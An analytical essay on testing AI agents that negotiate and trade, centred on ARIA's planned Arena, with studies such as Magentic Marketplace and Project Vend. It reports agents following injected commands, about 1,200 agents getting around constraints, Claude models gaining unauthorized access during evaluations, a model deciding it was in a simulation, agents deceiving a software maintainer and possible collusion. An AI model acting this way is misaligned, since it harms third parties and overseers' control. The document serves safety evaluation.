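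## Testing the components against adversaries

Suppose the laboratory agrees to pay £50 for each shared patient instead of a flat fee. The counting program gives the laboratory a total rounded to the nearest ten, as the clinic's policy requires, and passes the exact figure to a billing program. The invoice comes to £2,050, so the laboratory divides by 50 and learns the exact total, 41. Each program would pass a test on its own, but together they disclose the exact total that the clinic wanted to hide.

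An honest laboratory could find this leak by accident, but a dishonest one could propose a price per patient specifically to undo the rounding. If four components each handled 95% of cases correctly and failed independently, all four would succeed in only about 81% of cases, even without an opponent. An opponent who looks for the remaining 19% can make failures much more common.

Whole agents can also behave differently together than alone, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warned. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* describes a security evaluation at OpenAI where about 1,200 agents used shared infrastructure to exchange discoveries and get around some of their constraints, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed.

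### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whole transactions in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and each experiment ran five times.

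An order had value to a customer only if it met all her requirements. If her dishes cost $10 on average, an order that met them all was worth $20 to her, so buying it for $9 left her $11 better off. Paying $9 for a meal that missed one requirement left her $9 worse off.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Outcomes were worse with an ordinary text search, and worsened further as the search returned more businesses. Increasing the number of businesses returned from three to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

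These agents tended to accept the first offer, even though a careful shopper should benefit from a longer list. Depending on the model and market, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two effects combine. If an agent writes to three businesses that all meet the customer's needs, the first reply is sure to be suitable. If it writes to ten, of which only three are suitable, and each is equally likely to reply first, the first reply is suitable only 30% of the time. Someone testing the search tool alone might have counted the longer list as an improvement.

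Some businesses also put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, alarming claims about rivals or injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Injected commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. But the texts were fixed in advance, and neither side learned from earlier rounds. A business that could adapt could have exploited Sonnet 4.5 more easily by replying first with a mediocre offer, because in some conditions the model always accepted the first offer it received.

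### A shop with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss. In a later phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. The business did better, but the manager was often too lenient as well. A supervisor built on the same model as the agent it supervises may be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

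AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* describes the company's other tests, which include managing a simulated business and delivering items by robot in a home. Andon Labs wants to build organizations that run without human supervision, and its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, claims that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Bansal and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that agents should assist people with high-stakes transactions instead of replacing them. The studies of approval fatigue support Andon Labs' claim where people face a stream of routine prompts, but they are a weaker objection to having the clinic's manager approve a new kind of data release a few times a year.

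### ARIA's Arena

Andon Labs is now building the Arena for ARIA with two other companies, BT6 and Amodo Design. The design has changed considerably since early 2026.

| | Plans of February and March 2026 | Newest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Online at first, with physical tests later | A physical space in the UK |
| Agents' work | Complete set tasks while keeping to given security policies | Run organizations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services |
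| Red teams | Try to make other agents break their policies | Earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses |
| Prizes | Initial pool of £8 million, with £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season | A "multi-million pound" pool |
| Opening | Last quarter of 2026 | Early 2027 |

The February plan separated benchmarks from challenges. A benchmark would test one agent or component by itself, and anyone could download it and run it at home. A challenge would put several agents together in a live session. For comparison, ARIA planned to enter its own basic agent and its own basic red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

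The new design should be better at exposing failures like the £2,050 invoice, because agents will have to negotiate, deliver, bill and keep records in the same economy. But the results will be harder to compare, since an agent may do well in a season only because its rivals were weak. Keeping the same basic agent in every season would help. So would keeping the downloadable benchmarks, which a developer could use to find out which component had failed.

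ARIA has released an initial specification for comment, so the rules may still change. It funded earlier work on testing, including AgentMatrix at Imperial College London and LabTrust-Gym at Stanford University, but its list of completed projects includes no results for either.

### Scoring utility and security

The February plan scores each agent on utility, meaning how well it completes its tasks, and on security, meaning how well it keeps to its policies. Under the scheme in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), an agent that avoids leaks by never interacting scores badly on utility. Li and Shi similarly counted refusals as failures. The invented figures below show why it matters how the two scores are combined.

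| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs without a breach | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% weight on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50 | 90 |
| Careful | 60% | 98% | 79 | 94.2 |
| Balanced | 80% | 90% | 85 | 89 |
| Clumsy | 70% | 85% | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Obliging | 95% | 40% | 67.5 | 45.5 |

The ranking depends on the weights, and a user might choose different ones. The balanced agent ranks first with equal weights, but when security gets 90% of the weight, the careful agent ranks first and the agent that refuses everything beats the balanced one.

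Plotting both scores avoids the problem. Users can rule out the clumsy agent, because the balanced one scores higher on both. The other four form the frontier, where a higher score on one measure comes with a lower score on the other. The clinic might require a security score of at least 95% and pick the most useful agent that qualifies, which is the careful one. A restaurant taking bookings might prefer the balanced one.

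The Arena could also publish how often an agent completes its task without a breach, which can't be calculated from the two separate scores. The balanced agent fails 20% of its tasks and commits a breach in 10% of its runs. Its rate of safe success could be anywhere from 70%, if every breach happens during a completed task, to 80%, if every breach happens during a failed one. The Arena could also report breaches by severity, since revealing a patient's diagnosis is much worse than revealing a target price.

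ARIA argues that security is eventually part of usefulness, because an insecure agent is less useful in the long run, but it still wants to chart the two separately. Charting them separately matters more under the new design. If the Arena judged organizations by profit alone, a clinic's agent could leak patient records and still win, because the patients would bear most of the harm.

Even separate scores can miss harm to outsiders. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, which ARIA lists as a related project, agents share an economy and may bargain, coordinate or collude. Two sellers that agreed to raise prices could both complete their tasks and follow their own policies while every customer paid more.

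### What a clean record proves

Suppose the clinic's agent completes 300 test negotiations without a breach. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* clean trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 negotiations takes about 30,000 clean trials. A limit of 1% may be enough for a clinic that negotiates twice a year, but a platform that handles 100,000 negotiations could have up to 1,000 breaches.

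Some serious failures occur in far fewer than 1% of runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a random sample of 300 runs would contain no incident 99.4% of the time.

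The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred runs built from the same ten scenarios provide less evidence than 300 runs built from different scenarios. Agents can also affect each other's trials. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

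Most importantly, the rule assumes that the test cases resemble those the agent will meet in use. Anthropic's three incidents happened because a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet, although they had been told they had no access. The average over all 141,006 runs is a poor estimate of the risk when the environment is misconfigured in this way.

An adversary can choose the conditions that make a component fail. Suppose an agent handles 999 out of 1,000 kinds of message safely but reveals its lowest price in response to the other kind. If all the kinds are equally common, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing the failure. An adversary who finds it can send that kind of message every time, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to 100%. The earlier adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection had much the same effect.

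When red teams fail to break an agent, the result is hard to express as a failure rate. Testers can instead report how many attackers took part, how long they had, what they knew about the system and how much they could win. Proofs can cover every input within their assumptions, including those an adversary chooses. ARIA wants proofs like these alongside the Arena's results, but they will be easier to obtain for a counting program than for an agent that negotiates in English.

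### Tuning to the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. Social Europe compares agents that exploit gaps in their rewards to schools that teach to the test. Arena teams could do the same, for example by training an agent to recognize last season's attacks.

Scores can even rise by luck. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of an agent, and each has an 80% chance of passing any given case. On a test of 100 cases, the versions will average 80, but the best of them will typically score about 87. If the team enters that version and quotes its score, the agent will appear seven points better than it is. The organizers can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on cases nobody has seen. ARIA's plan to add or retire challenges each quarter would also help, though frequent changes make it harder to track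 progress.

An agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. Help Net Security reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the Mythos 5 model noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Other models might behave better when they suspect a test. An economy with real products and machines should reduce this problem, though an agent could still work out that it is in a competition.

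### Prizes that reward silence

Prizes attract people who would not otherwise test a system. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 for ways to make agents break their rules.

But prizes can encourage people to hide what they find. A red team that discovers two attacks may need only one to win this quarter, so it might save the other for the next. Suppose the second attack would win £20,000 next quarter, with a 30% chance that someone else finds it or a developer fixes the flaw first. Waiting is worth an expected £14,000, so the organizers would have to pay more than that for an immediate report. While the team waits, agents outside the competition would remain exposed. No affordable prize will attract an attacker who could earn more by using the flaw against real businesses.

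Teams could also enter weak agents under other names so that their own red teams can defeat them. ARIA lists fake identities on the leaderboard among the threats to the Arena, along with theft of other teams' strategies, attempts to shut down the servers, and agents that break out of their test environment. The organizers could limit fake entries by checking who is behind each team and paying for each distinct weakness found instead of each victory.

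### Handling what red teams find

ARIA wants anyone to be able to read the transcripts and results "at some point". Publication lets outsiders check the scores and fix their own agents, but a transcript of a successful attack also shows readers how to repeat it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer about the flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing.

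Not all researchers coordinate with a model's developer before publishing attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The researchers published the model's harmful answers, including steps for making chemicals, without first coordinating with Meta. Llama Scout's weights are public, so even if Meta released a safer version, people could keep using the old one. Software developers can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a weakness in a language model may require retraining, and the fix may not stop a slightly different attack. The Arena's organizers could publish the type of attack and the score immediately and withhold the exact text for longer.

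ARIA plans a Safety Oversight Committee to give independent opinions on disclosure, rule changes and challenges that might encourage dangerous abilities, but opinions alone will not contain an agent during a live test. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents tried to trick a volunteer who maintained open-source software into approving malicious code, and the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, but it was still surprised by how far they went. In the Arena, agents will also handle real money and machines, so the organizers will need payment limits, restricted network access and a way to stop the machines that no agent can override.

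## Why the components are missing, and whether to build them

Teams entering the Arena will have to build many of their own tools because few exist yet. Researchers have had the basic ideas for a long time. Automated trust negotiation and automatic protocol design both date from 2000, and cryptographers could count matches between hidden lists well before that. Several explanations for the gap are plausible, but some have better evidence than others.

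### Explanations for the gap

Some evidence suggests that demand for these components is low. According to Schmidt Sciences' call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups of agents today work for a single operator, which has little need to protect its agents from one another. Most entries in the blockchain registries are placeholders, which also suggests low demand. But demand may be low partly because the components are missing, since a clinic won't ask for a private count if it has never heard of one.

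Some of the tools are missing because building or running them took too much expert work or computing time. Proofs that a language model ran as claimed were far slower in 2024 than they are now. ARIA credits the cryptocurrency industry and large technology companies with driving progress in such cryptography over the past decade. Models have also only recently become able to write some of the security proofs that used to take experts months. But these obstacles cannot explain why the clinic has no private count, because the basic calculation takes little computation.

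The clinic may have nobody who can set up the count. The hardest security proofs clearly need rare skills, but a shortage of skills at the clinic's level remains conjecture, because ARIA gives no figures for its claim that large drug companies can afford private data-sharing and clinics cannot. A shortage of cryptographers would also explain only the lack of security reasoning, since asking a manager what she wants doesn't require cryptography.

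The lack of formal definitions is easier to document. Cryptographers can test the counting protocol against a simulator, but no accepted test of this kind exists for an agent that reads ordinary language. The laboratory's messages have to influence the clinic's agent for the two to negotiate, but nobody has defined where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins. ARIA compares AI security today to security before modern cryptography, and hopes for a theory comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Without a shared definition, developers of defences against prompt injection chose their own tests, and most of their defences then failed against attackers who adapted. However, the lack of a definition is less of an obstacle to building products than to guaranteeing their security. Engineers used early versions of TLS for years before anyone proved much about them.

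Another explanation is that no single firm would earn enough from shared tools to justify building them. Schmidt Sciences forecasts that market forces will solve some problems and leave others unsolved. However, Anthropic and Google have already built MCP, A2A and AP2 and opened them to everyone. These protocols help companies sell models, cloud services and payments. A tool that lets two strangers check each other might bring its maker much less, though nobody has measured the difference.

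Platforms may also prefer to remain intermediaries. ARIA says that two people's agents would probably have to deal through a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees. Such a platform has a motive to resist direct dealing, but there is no documented case of one blocking these tools. Google's donation of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance is weak evidence against such resistance, since a company can give away a standard and still profit from the traffic that uses it.

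Unclear liability is the least supported explanation for why the components are missing. A cautious company might keep its agents away from outsiders if it didn't know who would pay for the agents' mistakes. But the same uncertainty could make technical safeguards more attractive, and companies already sell agents that negotiate and buy.

### The economic case

ARIA's main argument for building the tools is that they would make many more agreements worthwhile. Krier makes this case at length in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, a delivery truck could save time by driving down a street where a child has asthma. Today, the council either bans trucks or lets them all through. With agents, the residents could charge a fee for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent would pay it or take another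 route. A neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth could pass without paying.

Suppose the shortcut saves the truck £1.50, and each of 40 households would accept 2p. The residents need 80p in total, so a deal would create 70p of surplus. No person would negotiate for that. Agents could, but only if finding, bargaining with and paying each household cost less than 1.75p. One of Solberg's 6.4-cent proofs would cost more than twice the payment to one household. Krier accepts that agents move some costs into computing and setup. He suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might eventually cost pennies, but gives no calculation for this.

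Lowering transaction costs also does not settle who should pay whom. If truck operators have a right to use the street, residents must pay them to stay away. Krier calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics. He notes that wealth affects the result even when transaction costs are zero, since a poor farmer may sell a right for a low price because he needs cash.

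When a deal needs many people's consent, any one of them can also hold out for an absurd price. Krier imagines a developer who must pay every homeowner on a street. His remedy is a club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. He claims that honesty is then the best strategy, but the homeowner with the highest entry can gain by overstating it. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £10,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £120,000 in total. Honest entries produce a price of £30,000 each. If the third homeowner enters £39,000, the developer still agrees, and she gains £9,000.

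The club could remove this temptation by letting the developer name a total and dividing it equally, so that nobody's entry would affect the price. But a bid of £60,000 would fail because the third homeowner's £20,000 share would be below her minimum, even though the three minimums total only £50,000. Krier also suggests an annual tax on the price each owner claims. At 2%, the exaggeration would cost the third homeowner £180 a year, which would deter her only if she thought the chance of such an offer was below 2% a year.

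*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes a result showing that private bargaining among three or more parties can fail to reach a stable, efficient outcome. Suppose a project earns £300 and needs any two of three companies. If two of them split the money equally, the third can offer one of them £200 and keep £100. The company now left out can then make a better offer, and the cycle could continue indefinitely. Faster agents would speed up the cycle without ending it. Binding commitments would end it, but would reward whichever two companies signed first. Ronald Coase knew of such examples and said they had not changed his views.

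### Congestion, unequal agents and market power

Some transaction costs are useful. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that effort can show how much someone wants something, and that AI has made it trivial to flood employers with tailored CVs. If 1,000 people each apply to five of 100 jobs, each employer receives 50 applications on average, all from people who chose that job over most of the others. If their agents apply to every job, each employer receives 1,000 applications and can't tell from them who is keen. Employers could use agents to sort the applications, or could charge a small refundable deposit, which would restore some of the transaction cost that agents had removed.

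Unequal agents are a more serious problem. Krier expects cheap agents to become good enough for everyone, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and would give poorer people vouchers for the tasks that matter most. But unlike a phone call, a negotiation can go worse for one person because the other has better technology. Krier also relies on customers to abandon agents that serve them badly, but the participants in Project Deal hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. ARIA worries about inequality too, but the only concrete help in its thesis is credits, hardware and grants for small teams in the Arena.

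Krier and Schmidt Sciences disagree about market power. Krier thinks switching costs are heading towards zero and network effects are far weaker than in social media. Schmidt Sciences thinks network effects and lock-in are strong enough to make improving established protocols more promising than replacing them. They are partly describing different things. A company can replace one model with another in an afternoon, but it can't leave a protocol that all its suppliers use. A personal agent that has spent years learning its principal's preferences would also be hard to leave, unless she could take with her the record of those preferences, which Krier says users should control.

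### Platforms, contract law and open infrastructure

People already have two ways to deal with strangers, so open infrastructure has to do better than both of them at something.

| | Platform that vouches for everyone | Contract law with human liability | Open infrastructure between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of trust | The operator checks members, holds the money and can expel cheats | A court can order a person or company to pay | Each side can check proofs, attestations and deposits |
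| Best suited to | Small, standard deals between strangers | Large or unusual deals between identifiable parties | Secrets that no outsider may see, and terms that a program can check |
| Main weakness | The operator sees everything and sets the fees | Court cases are slow and costly, and cannot undo a leak | Code handles unforeseen events badly |

A platform is the best choice for most everyday purchases. It can refund a buyer when a parcel never arrives, which a blockchain payment cannot do by itself, and it can ban dishonest sellers without using cryptography. If it charged 10%, the fee on a £12 sale would be £1.20, a reasonable price for that protection. But on the clinic's £24,000 a year, the fee would be £2,400, and the platform's operator might also want to see the patient list.

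Contract law is better suited to promises that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as careful record-keeping over several years. It works only if each agent has an identifiable person or company behind it and the sum in dispute is large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A payment of 80p would need escrow instead. Even Krier, who wants much less central planning, says courts must remain available if the trucking company refuses to pay.

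The advantage of open infrastructure is clearest when neither side will show its data to anyone. The clinic and the laboratory could use it for the count. An ordinary contract could cover the laboratory's promise not to pass on the total, and their banks could handle the fee. There may also be demand, still mostly hypothetical, from agents that make thousands of tiny agreements across different companies, because no single platform covers them all and no court would hear their disputes.

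Some new infrastructure could run on existing protocols. For example, the two sides' agents could send the messages of a private count over A2A, which would not need to interpret them. Schmidt Sciences' approach of testing existing protocols and adding features such as reputation and commitment is therefore compatible with much of what ARIA wants to build.

### Secret deals against everyone else

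The same tools could help agents cheat the public. ARIA's thesis warns that teaching agents cryptography may let them, or people who misuse them, "collude and cartelise against humans".

Cartels are often unstable because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn £100 a day at an agreed high price, but one that undercuts the other earns £150 that day. If software can reliably detect the lower price, and the seller then loses a deposit of more than £50, undercutting no longer pays. A smart contract could hold the deposits and impose the penalty without a court, and cryptography could hide the agreement from regulators.

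Krier presents a similar ability as a benefit. In his essay, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name one non-negotiable price for accepting a factory's pollution. Landlords' agents could use the same method to set rents. Only law and public policy distinguish the two coalitions, so regulators need a way to learn when one exists.

Besides the Arena's oversight committee, ARIA's thesis proposes publication by default after 60 days, with delays for dangerous weaknesses. These measures apply only to the programme, and ARIA expects most of the resulting tools to be open source, so a cartel could use them without entering the Arena. The thesis also lists steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking ones, among the abilities that could create new forms of coordination, and describes it as a way to conceal interactions from oversight. That is hard to reconcile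 with the warning about cartels. The joint research fund described below is a better answer, since it covers methods for detecting collusion and hidden communication. ARIA could also fairly say that cryptography is already public and that determined colluders need no help, but easy tools would still help less determined ones collude.

### Verification and surveillance

Making the world easier for agents to check also makes people easier to monitor. In Krier's example, the street needs a record of which trucks entered and when. Its prices could also reveal private information, because an unusually high fee for fumes outside one house suggests that someone there is ill. Krier proposes zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. A zero-knowledge proof would not hide the price, because the truck's agent needs to know it. Setting one price for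 the whole street would reveal less.

The option to prove something can also become pressure to prove it. Krier describes a health insurer that offers a discount after examining a customer's eating habits. Suppose three equally large groups cost the insurer £400, £600 and £800 per customer, and everyone pays the average, £600. The first group proves its good habits and pays £400. The average cost of the others rises to £700, so the second group shares its data too and pays £600. Sharing was voluntary, but the insurer can now infer the last group's habits from its silence and charge its members £800.

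ARIA acknowledges that making the real world more verifiable could invite new surveillance. It plans to ban uses that could lead to surveillance, require strict privacy accounting for any human data, and forbid biometric inferences in the Arena. These are sensible rules for a competition, but they would not bind an insurer that adopted the tools later. Protecting the insurer's customers would require a law limiting what insurers may ask for.

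### Disloyal agents and AI that only advises

Secure coordination does not help a principal whose own agent betrays it. ARIA leaves alignment mainly to the rest of the industry. It tells applicants that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage, and points to its separate Safeguarded AI programme. Dividing the funding this way is reasonable, but alignment and coordination interact. A principal can refuse a deal that a disloyal agent only recommends, but if the agent can make binding commitments, the principal may discover the betrayal too late to withdraw. The tools should therefore limit what an agent can commit to by itself, and allow a cooling-off period for large commitments.

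Some researchers would avoid such agents altogether. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that superintelligent agents could be catastrophic, and proposed AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. ARIA describes this as a choice between AI that advises and AI that executes. It replies that agents are coming anyway and need the right infrastructure, and that the two views "are not necessarily opposed but deserve more examination".

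The first part of the reply is a fair prediction about what companies will do, but it does not show that ARIA should speed them up. Better infrastructure would make agents safe enough for more tasks, so more people would use them. The second part is stronger than ARIA suggests. An AI adviser could draft the clinic's policy, propose a protocol with a proof that ordinary software can check, and explain the final report, while the manager made every decision. Only negotiation would normally need an agent acting alone, and even there the manager could enter one figure in a midpoint program. But ARIA also counts it as success if people can use the tools without regular human intervention, and there the two views conflict.

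The case for building these components is strong when they are just as useful with an agent that only gives advice. Libraries of proven protocols, tests of policies and independent records would help even people who never let an agent sign anything. The case is weaker for tools that let language models make secret and irreversible commitments, because there is not yet a reliable way for regulators to detect collusion or for principals to detect disloyalty.

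### Who funds the work

ARIA's £49.8 million programme offers teams between £100,000 and £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects in the tooling track, but not the amount each receives.

| Project | Led by |
|---|---|
| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure | Martin Kleppmann, University of Cambridge, and Martin Pompéry, SINE Foundation |
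| Project HAMMER | Davide Crapis, Multiscalar Intelligence |
| Agentic Security Reasoner for Emerging Multi-agent Protocols | Tariq Elahi, University of Edinburgh |
| Dovetail, on automated design of interaction protocols | Samuele Marro, Institute for Decentralized AI |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench, on auditing and verifying cryptographic protocols | Peter Gilbert, RDI Foundation |
| Manufacturing Grounding for Cyber-Physical Trust | Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion, Matta |
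| Physical Watermarking, which embeds marks in robots' movements | Amanda Prorok, University of Cambridge |

Three of the seven projects are about designing or checking protocols, and two are about the physical world. No title mentions capturing requirements, although a project that builds a whole agent might include it. ARIA also funds two theory teams. Their subjects include models that prove their own answers, which Amit and colleagues tested on common divisors, and whether developers can build confidentiality into AI itself.

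In its call for proposals, ARIA planned to fund four to six tooling teams and, for fundamental research, three Research Centres and four to 12 other teams. It has exceeded its plan for tools and fallen well short on theory, where the lack of definitions is best documented. ARIA is still inviting proposals for the three centres. Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October 2026 as a cut-off date for applications, with further reviews each quarter. The nine current teams would receive at most £27 million in total, so ARIA has money to fund more theory after paying for the Arena and its prizes.

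The Schmidt Sciences call belongs to a smaller joint fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the fund in June, with up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, supported by Google.org. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, so the fund could pay for only about ten grants of the larger size. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of whole populations of agents, existing infrastructure, and methods of oversight. The work on test environments and oversight would help with the weaknesses that ARIA's own programme leaves open.

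The two efforts are not independent evidence that the need is real. Schmidt Sciences names ARIA's thesis as one of three papers that inspired its call, and ARIA contributes to the fund. The thesis takes its street-pricing example from Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, another of the funders. In his essay, Krier thanks Alex Obadia, ARIA's programme director, for comments. Paying customers would be better evidence, and ARIA's plans include engineers to help companies adopt the tools.
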